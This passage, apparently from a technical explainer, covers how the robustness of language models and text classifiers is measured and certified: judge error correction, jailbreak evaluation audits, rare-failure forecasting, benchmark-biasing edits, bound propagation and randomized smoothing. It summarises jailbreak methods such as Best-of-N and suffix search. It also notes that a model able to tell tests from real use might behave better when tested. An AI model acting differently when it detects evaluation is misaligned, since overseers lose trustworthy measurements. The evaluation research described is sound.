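Their second claim, that the problems are harder to solve, is partly about the search for attacks. With images, programs that use little compute find failures better than people do. Text is harder to search because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount and see whether that helps, and people still find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues' contest supports this, since the human attackers succeeded in every scenario. But the team's automated search also beat two defences more than 95% of the time, so there is no shortage of attacks on today's defences. The difficulty is knowing when a search has been thorough enough. This is mainly a problem for defenders, who can't tell whether a defence held because it was strong or because the attack was weak.

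Rando and colleagues also see little hope of provable defences, because a proof needs a defined set of attacks. That is a good reason to doubt guarantees against every possible prompt, but it doesn't rule out guarantees against a narrower set. Image classifiers are also a weak standard for comparison, since the paper itself describes their resistance to small pixel changes as largely unsolved after a decade.

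The third claim, about evaluation, has good support. A defence can look excellent because it makes the model useless, so a test must also measure how well the model performs ordinary tasks. When He and colleagues trained Llama-8B to imitate correct actions under RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%. Companies also update closed models without notice, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat. Results conflict even for models that anyone can download. In experiments on such models, published success rates for TextFooler on IMDB range from 7% to 85%.

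The paper's full title says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", which is more than the paper's argument supports, because if progress is hard to measure, so is a lack of it. The abstract is more careful and warns that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

Robustness is hard to measure partly because researchers use language models to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues give the example of a defence that filters a chatbot's answers with a model similar to the judge. The defence could score almost perfectly because the filter and the judge fail to detect the same harmful answers.

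## How reliably can failures be counted?

A program can score a sentiment classifier because the correct answer is one of two labels. Suppose the shop also has a language model write replies to customers. A reply might promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer, and there is no list of wrong replies to check it against. A judge, either a person or another model, has to read each reply and decide whether it is a failure. Large tests mostly use models because people are slow and expensive, and the judge's mistakes become part of the score.

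### How a judge's mistakes enter the score

Suppose 2% of the model's replies are real failures, and the judge catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the good replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 16 of the 20 failures and 98 of the 980 good ones. The measured failure rate is 11.4%, nearly six times the true rate, and only about one in seven flagged replies is a real failure.

If θ is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate m is

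$$m = \theta s + (1-\theta) f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

In this example, the correction gives (0.114 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. To estimate s and f, people and the judge label the same sample of replies.

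When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on f. It would be 0.6% if the shop estimated f as 11% instead of 10%, and 3.4% if it estimated 9%. With 1,000 good replies labelled by people, the uncertainty formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of about 2.6 percentage points either way, however many replies the judge scores. With failures this rare and a judge this prone to false alarms, the shop would do better to ignore the judge and pay people to label 1,000 randomly chosen replies, which would leave a margin of about 0.9 points.

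### When the judge's error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the test as on the labelled sample. Suppose an attack leaves the true failure rate at 2% but makes the replies stranger, so that the judge wrongly flags 20% of the good ones. The measured rate rises to 21.2%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 16%, so the attack appears to have increased failures eightfold when it hasn't changed the true rate.

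The same problem arises when one judge scores two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions with known answers, so every estimate could be checked. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
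| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected, with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, with separate human labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the usual correction made a wrong answer much worse. The quantity s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies every error. Separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the uncertainty range then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, gave the right winner but made the lead three times too large.

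Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates differ. But in maths the rates did not clearly differ, and applying the same correction to every model still led to a confident conclusion that one model was worse when the results were almost tied.

### What people found when they checked the judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether attacks disturb judges this much. The researchers used five attacks to send 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak test, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The simplest attack repeated the request unchanged. Another, Best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 versions with random spelling changes. Two others searched for a string of characters to add to the request, one guided by a judge's scores. The fifth used a second model to keep rewriting the request.

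A judge called StrongREJECT first screened the answers, and people then rated 6,642 of the answers it had flagged. They counted an answer as harmful if the model at least partly complied, even if its instructions wouldn't work. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but the size of its balanced sample agrees with the counts.)

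The researchers then tried four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so that guessing would score 50%. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the plain requests, HarmBench's own judge was right as little as 45% of the time, compared with up to 58% for a larger Gemma model. Making the judges stricter or more lenient did not solve the problem. On Llama's answers, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful answer above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

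These figures describe the doubtful cases, because StrongREJECT had already removed the obvious refusals. Most judges would probably recognise those refusals, so accuracy across all answers would be much higher. But an attack's success rate is based on the number of flagged answers, which depends largely on the doubtful cases. The four judges were also specialised safety models, and a current general-purpose model might do better.

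Attacks that make many tries benefit most from false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless answers would almost certainly produce at least one apparent success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. This correction can only lower a rate. It leaves out any harmful answers that the judge, StrongREJECT, may have missed, because nobody labelled the answers it let through.

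Besides this correction, the researchers suggest collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are real failures and the errors are independent, ten flagged answers give a 92% chance that at least one is real. They also selected 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy. That figure is probably optimistic because they used the judges' accuracy to choose the requests, and a test limited to these requests would miss harms that are harder to recognise. Combining judges did not solve the problem, since on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

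The study did not cover models with added defences. Some defences make a model answer dangerous requests with gibberish, which might confuse judges even more. The researchers also caution that other attacks and models could give different results.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose people check 300 of the shop's replies and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the replies are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

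$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%.$$

For n clean trials, the limit is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. A service that handles a million requests a day could pass 300 trials without a failure and still fail about 10,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million clean trials. If the judge checking the trials caught only 80% of failures, the limit after 300 clean trials would be about 1.25% instead of 1%.

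A test that finds no failures is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how likely such a clean result is under two possible failure rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. If the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean trials could not double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

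Developers' reports of zero failures often can't support even these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected zero or near-zero results in developers' reports. OpenAI's results came from repeated tries at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 tries at each. Even 300 tries at one task reveal very little about other tasks. A reported 0% with no number of trials puts no upper limit on the true failure rate, and the figure may be rounded. Poor reporting of uncertainty is also common in benchmark research. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

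### Do the tests resemble real use?

The 1% limit applies to requests like those in the test. If the shop tested 300 polite questions about deliveries, the result is little evidence of how often the model fails with angry customers who want refunds.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38% of the real conversations as tests. Tests can therefore be recognisably different from real use, and a model that can tell the difference might behave better when it recognises a test.

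Their alternative starts with real conversations between users and an older model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next reply, and use a judge to measure how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour occur. After release, they run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

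The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates later observed. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and later found it in 35.2, a rate 21 times as high. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and expect to be able to fix many of them.

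For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half. The comparison also can't show the judge's errors, because the same judge produced both rates. They could agree closely even if the judge missed half of the failures each time.

### Predicting failures too rare to observe

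Several recent methods use small tests to estimate the rates of failures so rare that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that has never caused a failure may still have a small chance of doing so. They measure this chance for a few hundred prompts and use the ten riskiest to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. If Q(n) is the failure chance that only one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that

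$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) = c + d\,\ln n,$$

where c and d are constants fitted to those ten prompts. For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure chance above 1 in 100,000, and one in 1,000 has a chance above 1 in 10,000. The formula then predicts that one prompt in 100,000 has a chance above about 1 in 360.

They tested the method on prompts asking Anthropic's models for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, and their predictions were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which avoided the need for a judge but missed responses that gave the same information in other words. Both sets of prompts came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method would work against attackers who change their approach.

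Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how often a jailbreak will succeed if the attacker keeps trying. A simple forecast assumes that a request which failed 100 times will always fail, which makes it too low. Their method assumes instead that the chance of success varies between requests in a regular way (a beta distribution). If R(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n tries, then

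$$R(N) \approx 1 - \bigl(1-R(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. With R(100) = 60% and α = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. But automatic judges also decided the results that the forecasts had to match. One of them was the HarmBench judge, which did badly in the human audit, so some of the successes may have been false alarms.

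Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make rare failures easier to observe by altering the model so that it fails more often. They then weight each failure by the original model's probability of writing that answer divided by the altered model's. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten and the original one time in 10,000, each failure gets a weight of 1/1,000, so about 50 failures in 500 samples give an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and the 10,000 ordinary samples used for comparison can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000.

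Their ordinary samples also show how many failures one try can miss. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. StrongREJECT judged the answers, with a stricter threshold than in the human audit. A false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests at least once. False alarms can't be that common for every model, since the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The 74% figure may still be too high.

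### Edits that lower one model's score

Even when a program can check every answer, someone can bias a comparison of models by rewording the questions. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, edited 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. They looked for edits that made one chosen model answer wrongly while two others still answered correctly. The table shows the three models' accuracy before and after some of these attacks.

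| Chosen model | Edits | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74% | 69% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | Words | 74% | 71% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | Characters | 75% | 69% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Characters | 75% | 63% | 59% |

None of these attacks changed the ranking of the models, but word edits aimed at Qwen did. Qwen's accuracy fell to 47% and Mistral's to 51%, so Qwen went from 15 points ahead to four behind. The paper's largest drops are less reliable because they come from college chemistry questions alone, and they are not in the table.

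Dubrovsky and colleagues also trained a model to rephrase questions in one model's favour. The rephrasing raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by five points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 16. A company could reword questions this way to make its own product look better, and a reader who saw only the final scores could not tell.

The experiment used small, older models, and some edits put odd words into technical questions. The other models' correct answers are some evidence that the edited questions still made sense. Even without cheating, a lead of a few points on a leaderboard may depend on the particular wording of the questions. Dubrovsky and colleagues recommend independent audits and random sets of questions that the organisers replace regularly.

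## How can a classifier be proved correct under every swap from a word list?

Under the word lists that Jia and colleagues used, a typical IMDB review has about 10<sup>31</sup> permitted rewordings. Checking them all at a billion per second would take roughly 300 trillion years. Jia and colleagues instead used bound propagation, which let them compute certificates for 1,000 reviews in five seconds. For each layer of the network, this method computes a range that contains every value the layer can take under any permitted rewording. If even the worst value in the final range gives the right label, the classifier is correct on every rewording.

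### From word boxes to a final score

A network first converts each word into a word vector. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each vector has just two entries, x and y, and that the shop's classifier labels a message negative when its final score is above zero. The only replaceable word in a message is "dull", at (2, 1), and the list allows swapping it for "drab", at (1.5, 0.5), or "boring", at (2.5, 1). Bound propagation draws the smallest box that contains all three points and has sides parallel to the axes, so x runs from 1.5 to 2.5 and y from 0.5 to 1.

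If the first layer computes 2x − y, its largest possible value combines the largest x with the smallest y, which gives 4.5. The smallest possible value is 2. For any weighted sum with weights w and constant b, a box with centre c and half-widths r gives the range

$$w \cdot c + b \;\pm\; |w| \cdot r,$$

where |w| is w with every minus sign removed.

Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so we only need to apply it to the two ends of the range, which here stay at 2 and 4.5. If the last layer subtracts 1, the final score lies between 1 and 3.5. This range is entirely above zero, so all three words are certain to get the negative label. Their actual scores are 2, 1.5 and 3, so the range is wider than necessary, but the proof still works.

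A longer message has one box per word, and the same rules combine the boxes. A ten-word message with five options for each word has nearly ten million versions, but the calculation uses only ten boxes to cover them.

Some networks also multiply two values that can both vary. The extremes of a product are always among the four products of the end points, so the program computes all four and keeps the largest and smallest. Others use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A word's weight is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible. If ℓ and u are the lower and upper bounds on the scores, the upper bound on the weight of word c is

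$$\frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{\ell_j}}.$$

With more than two labels, the lowest possible score for the correct label has to exceed the highest possible score for every other label.

### Why the proof can fail for a robust classifier

Suppose instead that a word has two permitted forms, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the score is x + y − 0.5. Both forms score 0.5, so the classifier is robust. But the smallest box around them is the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the proof fails because the corner (0, 0) scores −0.5, even though no word lies there.

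A tighter shape would solve the problem. On the straight line between the two forms, x + y is always 1 and the score is always 0.5. The general version of this shape is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. According to *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), the computation needed to construct a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while for a box it grows only in proportion. Word vectors often have 300 dimensions.

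Another solution is to move the points. If the network represents each word by the sum x + y and the difference x − y, the two forms become (1, 1) and (1, −1). The smallest box around them is a line segment on which the sum is always 1, so the proof succeeds. Jia and colleagues let their networks learn such a transformation before drawing the boxes. Without it, they could not train a convolutional network, which processes short runs of words, to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

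### Training a network for the proof

Bound propagation works badly on networks trained in the usual way, so Jia and colleagues made the bound part of the training. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. They reduced a mixture of that loss and the worst loss that the bounds allow:

$$(1-\kappa)\,\text{loss on the original text} \;+\; \kappa\,\text{upper bound on the loss over all swaps}.$$

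Training started with tiny boxes and κ at zero, and both increased gradually. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by five points. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual.

| Network | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: certified accuracy | Training with bounds: accuracy under attack | Training with bounds: certified accuracy |
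|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 9.6% | 0.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Recurrent (reads word by word) | 6.9% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Training with bounds made all three networks much more robust on IMDB, and the accuracy that could be proved nearly matched the accuracy under attack. The attack took over three hours on 1,000 reviews, while the proof took five seconds. Of the reviews on which an attack succeeded against the convolutional network, only 14% had received more than 70% confidence in the right label before the attack, compared with 92% after ordinary training.

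The guarantee came with the drop in ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% that the first section mentioned. The convolutional network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, so it had not simply memorised them and failed on new ones. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might improve accuracy. For the shop, the guarantee would mean about eight more mislabelled reviews in every hundred, even if nobody attacked it.

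Newer results on the same task are only slightly better. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, trained a small recurrent network that labelled 83.7% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly and had a certified accuracy of about 75%. They used the same kind of word list but cut reviews off at 512 words, so the comparison is approximate. They also certified about 72% of the reviews against swaps in both the review and a block of neutral text repeated any number of times before it.

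Their measurements suggest why training matters so much. For very small changes to the word vectors, they divided the loss of certainty that the bounds allow by the loss that the network's actual sensitivity would produce. A perfect bound would give a ratio of 1. The ratio was between 1.65 and 2.01 after training with bounds, but between 508 and 178,000 after ordinary training. Under word swaps, the bounds certified no predictions by the ordinarily trained networks, while attacks reduced those networks' accuracy to about 50%, so their robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%.

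The certificates assume exact arithmetic. A deployed network rounds its numbers, usually to about seven digits, so it differs slightly from the function in the proof. Xie and Alanwar repeated most of their checks with every rounding error counted against the proof, and no certificate for the trained networks changed. These checks make mistakes in the calculation unlikely, but strictly speaking they don't certify the rounded network.

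### Depth and attention

Each layer widens a range that is already slightly too wide. Xie and Alanwar give an example in which the loss of precision grows without limit. A recurrent network stores two numbers in its memory. At each word, it rotates them by 45 degrees, shrinks them by about 15%, and adds an input of at most ε. The memory never gets further than 4.7ε from zero. But a rotated square doesn't fit inside an upright square of the same size, so bound propagation uses a larger one at every step. After 50 words, the square extends more than 22,000ε in each direction.

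Trained networks show the same effect. Xie and Alanwar changed the vector of one word in LSTMs and GRUs, two common recurrent designs, and measured the largest change they could certify. That change was typically about one ten-thousandth as large when the word was 16 words further from the end of the text. Their 75% result comes from a design that only multiplies each number in its memory by a factor between 0 and 1, so nothing rotates. For deep networks in general, Casadio and colleagues put the limit of simple bound propagation at about ten layers.

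Large language models are transformers, which have many layers and rely on attention. Attention multiplies values computed from pairs of words to set how much weight each word gets. Boxes give loose bounds here because they don't record how values depend on each other. If a number lies between −1 and 1, its square lies between 0 and 1, but the product rule treats the two factors as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. The softmax rule is also too loose. When two words have scores between 0 and 1, it allows each a weight of up to 0.73, or 1.46 in total, although the weights always add up to 1.

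More precise methods replace the fixed ends of a range with sloping limits that keep track of the inputs. Take two numbers q and k between 0 and 1. Their product is never more than q and never more than k, so either can serve as an upper limit. If q is 1 and k is 0, the limit k is exact and the limit q is far too high. An earlier method always used the same one. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use a mixture,

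$$qk \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,k,$$

and have a program search for the value of α between 0 and 1 that works best for each product.

The tests covered sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact relative of BERT with four layers. The aim was to certify the largest possible change to a single word's vector. The search hardly helped with one layer, but with six it certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method did. The average time per task on SST-2's film reviews, however, rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. Those 16 minutes covered changes to only one word, whereas the certificates for the small convolutional network covered every replaceable word in a review at once.

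In Casadio and colleagues' survey, the methods whose proofs have no chance of error had reached networks of about a million parameters. Llama-3-8B has about 8,000 times as many. (Randomized smoothing, which the next section explains, works on much larger models but accepts a small chance of error.) Bound propagation also needs the network's parameters, so the shop couldn't use it on a model it reaches only through an online service.

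### The difficulty of an exact answer

An exact method would certify every robust classifier, but it may take far too long. Yang and colleagues describe the problem using complexity classes, which group problems by how hard they are to solve or check. For networks in general, finding a failure belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, because running the altered text through the model is enough to reveal the wrong label. Ruling out all failures belongs to coNP, where a counterexample is quick to check but there may be no short proof that none exists. Counting the failures is at least as hard as every problem in the class #P, which includes counting the solutions to any NP problem.

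These classifications don't prove that a fast exact method is impossible, since such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, an open question in computer science. The classifications also describe networks in general, and particular cases can be much easier.

One easier case is a fixed limit on the number of swaps. If a review has n replaceable words with at most v alternatives each, the number of ways to swap exactly r of them is at most

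$$\binom{n}{r} v^r.$$

For a fixed limit r on the number of swapped words, the number of combinations grows only as a power of the review's length. With 100 replaceable words and four alternatives each, there are about 10 million ways to swap three words and about a billion ways to swap four. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing every combination when the limit is low.

Small networks are also easier to prove correct. A ReLU either passes a number on unchanged or outputs zero, so a program can consider the two possibilities separately, and within each combination of possibilities the network is a simple weighted sum. A hundred ReLUs have up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, but a good program can rule out most of them early. Casadio and colleagues used one such program, Marabou, on networks with about 10,000 parameters, and it proved more cases than the approximate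 methods did.

### Limiting slope and curvature

A proof can also limit how quickly the output changes as the input changes, instead of following ranges through the network. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) calculate a limit on the slope of the output and train the network to keep it low. They argue that bound propagation is effective only for about two substitutions. That doesn't fit the results of Jia and colleagues, whose certificates allow every listed word to change.

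S-GBT, which Bouri and colleagues published in June 2026, adds a limit on curvature, or how quickly the slope itself changes. Let M<sub>j</sub> be the steepest slope in input number j anywhere in the permitted region, and T<sub>jk</sub> the greatest curvature in inputs j and k. If a swap changes each input number by δ<sub>j</sub>, the output changes by at most

$$\sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

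Adding the second sum can't tighten the certificates, though Bouri and colleagues say it does. M<sub>j</sub> already covers the steepest slope in the whole region, so the first sum is a valid limit by itself and the second can only loosen it. A curvature term could help if the first sum used the slope at the original text instead. Penalising curvature during training may still make a network harder to attack.

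The experiments used small convolutional and recurrent networks, not transformers. The abstract reports that "certified robust accuracy" rose by up to 23.4%, but this figure is accuracy under an attack, so it is not a lower bound on robustness. It also counts only texts the network had labelled correctly before the attack. Multiplying accuracy under attack by accuracy on unaltered texts gives a fairer estimate of the share of all reviews each network would still get right. The table shows this estimate for IMDB reviews under PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet.

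| Network and training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Share of correct labels that survived the attack | Estimated accuracy under attack, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, slope only | 90.2% | 76.3% | 69% |
| Convolutional, S-GBT | 79.4% | 80.3% | 64% |
| Recurrent, slope only | 89.6% | 76.8% | 69% |
| Recurrent, S-GBT | 88.4% | 86.1% | 76% |

S-GBT helped the recurrent network but made the convolutional one worse overall, because the convolutional network lost more on unaltered reviews than it gained under attack. The 23.4-point gain comes from Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic. The same calculation reduces that gain to about eight points, from 49% to 57%.

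### What the word list leaves out

A certificate covers only swaps on the word list. Jia and colleagues allowed each word up to eight neighbours, using word vectors designed to keep opposites apart, and then used a language model to remove replacements that made the text implausible. By their count, 24,389 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary had no neighbours, so the certificate covers no swaps for those words. It also doesn't cover insertions, deletions or misspellings.

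Some protection may extend to words outside the list, although no proof covers them. Bouri and colleagues used three programs that take replacement words from different sources to attack a convolutional network trained with bound propagation. About 76% of the network's correct labels stayed correct under each attack.

Giving neighbouring words the same vector would be a simple way to ensure that no swap changes the label, but the classifier could then no longer tell praise from a complaint. As the first section described, a chain of neighbours links "good" to "bad" and "terrible", so all three words would have the same vector.

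The same chain limits what any certificate can achieve. Each word in the chain from "good" to "terrible" can fill the blank in "A … film". If a classifier had a certificate for every one of these messages, each would have to get the same label as the next, so "A good film" and "A terrible film" would get the same label. A classifier that labels both correctly must therefore lack a certificate for at least one of the messages, unless a filter breaks the chain. A longer word list covers more of what an attacker might write, but it also creates more of these chains.

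### Regions of vectors and real sentences

A proof about word vectors covers every point in a region, but most of those points do not correspond to any word. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. When a box surrounds the vectors of the listed words, a proof can fail unnecessarily because of a point that matches no word, as it did at the corner (0, 0). A successful proof still covers every listed swap.

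The problem is worse when researchers draw a ball around a single vector, as Liu and colleagues did. A small ball is easy to certify but may contain no other word or sentence, in which case the certificate covers no actual change to the text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. To detect it, Casadio and colleagues report two percentages. Verifiability is the share of regions that a program can certify, and generalisability is the share of a set of reworded sentences whose vectors fall inside those regions. As they made the balls larger, generalisability rose and verifiability fell.

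They studied questions for which a wrong label could have legal or medical consequences, such as the many ways of asking a chatbot whether it is human. They generated rewordings of each question, including typos and paraphrases, and drew a box around the group's vectors. They also rotated the axes to make the box fit more closely. These boxes did better than balls on both percentages, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape.

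The boxes can still contain sentences that don't belong there. One question in the collection was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model paraphrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the vector of that sentence falls inside a certified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will give it the wrong label.

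Their proofs also cover only the last part of the system, a small network that labels the vector a large pretrained model produces from each sentence. They don't guarantee that the large model will turn a customer's new wording of the question into a vector inside a certified box.

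## How does voting over randomly altered copies give a guarantee for larger models?

Unlike bound propagation, randomized smoothing needs only a model's labels. A program makes many copies of a text, alters each at random, has the model label every copy, and takes the majority vote as the answer. An attacker who changes a few words can affect only some of the copies, so the answer stays the same if the majority is large enough. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) favors smoothing for large models because it works with any model design.

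### Hiding most of the words

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, alter the copies by hiding words. Suppose the shop receives a 20-word complaint, and each copy shows two randomly chosen words and blanks out the other 18. There are then 190 possible copies.

Now suppose an attacker changes three words of the complaint. A copy that hides all three is identical to the copy of the original with the same blanks, so the model has to give it the same label. The share of copies that hide all three is

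$$\binom{17}{2} \Big/ \binom{20}{2} = \frac{136}{190} \approx 0.716.$$

The other 0.284 show at least one changed word, and in the worst case the attacker flips all of those votes. If at least 0.80 of the original's copies voted "negative", at least 0.516 still do, which is a majority, so the label does not change. With a fourth changed word, the share of copies showing a change rises to 0.368. The "negative" vote could then fall to 0.432, so a vote share of 0.80 does not guarantee the label against four changes.

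For a text of h words with k visible and d changed, a vote share of p is enough when

$$p - \Delta > \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

The calculation doesn't depend on which new words the attacker chooses. A synonym, a misspelling and a nonsense word each count as one change, so the defender doesn't need to guess the attacker's word list.

The disadvantage is that masking can certify nothing unless each copy hides more than half of the words. A changed word appears in a share k/h of the copies. With ten of the 20 words visible, that share is half, and an attacker who changes one word could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie.

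### Two problems with the published masking results

Zeng and colleagues use a looser condition than this one. They multiply Δ by β, the share of the exposed copies that voted for the winning label before the attack, because an attacker gains nothing from copies that already voted the other way. This is correct if β describes the words the attacker changes. But they estimate β for randomly chosen words, find that it is close to p, and use p instead, even though an attacker would choose the words that matter most.

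In the 20-word complaint, their approximation puts the loss from four changes at 0.80 × 0.368, or 0.295. That leaves 0.505 of the vote, so the complaint gets a certificate for four changes. But suppose all 70 copies showing any of those four words voted "negative", along with 82 of the other 120. That is 152 votes out of 190, or exactly 0.80. By changing the four words, the attacker could flip all 70 and leave only 82 votes, or 43%, so the certificate would be wrong.

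The published radii also seem to be one word too high. A text's radius is the largest number of changes its certificate covers. The procedure printed in the paper tries increasing values of d until the condition fails, then returns the value that failed instead of the last one that passed. On SST-2, the paper reports a median radius of one word when the copies hide only 20% of the words. One changed word would then appear in about 80% of the copies, so a radius of one fails even the looser condition.

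In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran the masking method on AG News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic. Their median radii were exactly one word lower than the published ones at all three masking rates. Zeng and colleagues' main claim is that more than half of the texts are certified against any five changed words on AG News and any two on SST-2, but the correct figures are probably four and one.

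### From a sample of copies to a guarantee

A 200-word review with 20 words visible has about 10<sup>27</sup> possible copies, so the program has to estimate the vote share from a sample. Zeng and colleagues use 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 5,000 to estimate its share of the vote. They then replace p with a lower confidence bound, a value that the true share exceeds with 95% confidence.

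If the model labels 4,100 of 5,000 copies of the 20-word complaint "negative", the share is 82% and the lower bound is about 0.811, which is enough to certify three changes. If it labels 82 of 100 copies "negative", the share is the same, but the lower bound is about 0.74, which is enough to certify only two.

The 5% chance of error applies to each text separately. With 5,000 copies, the shop could reduce it to 0.1%, and the bound would fall only from 0.811 to 0.803.

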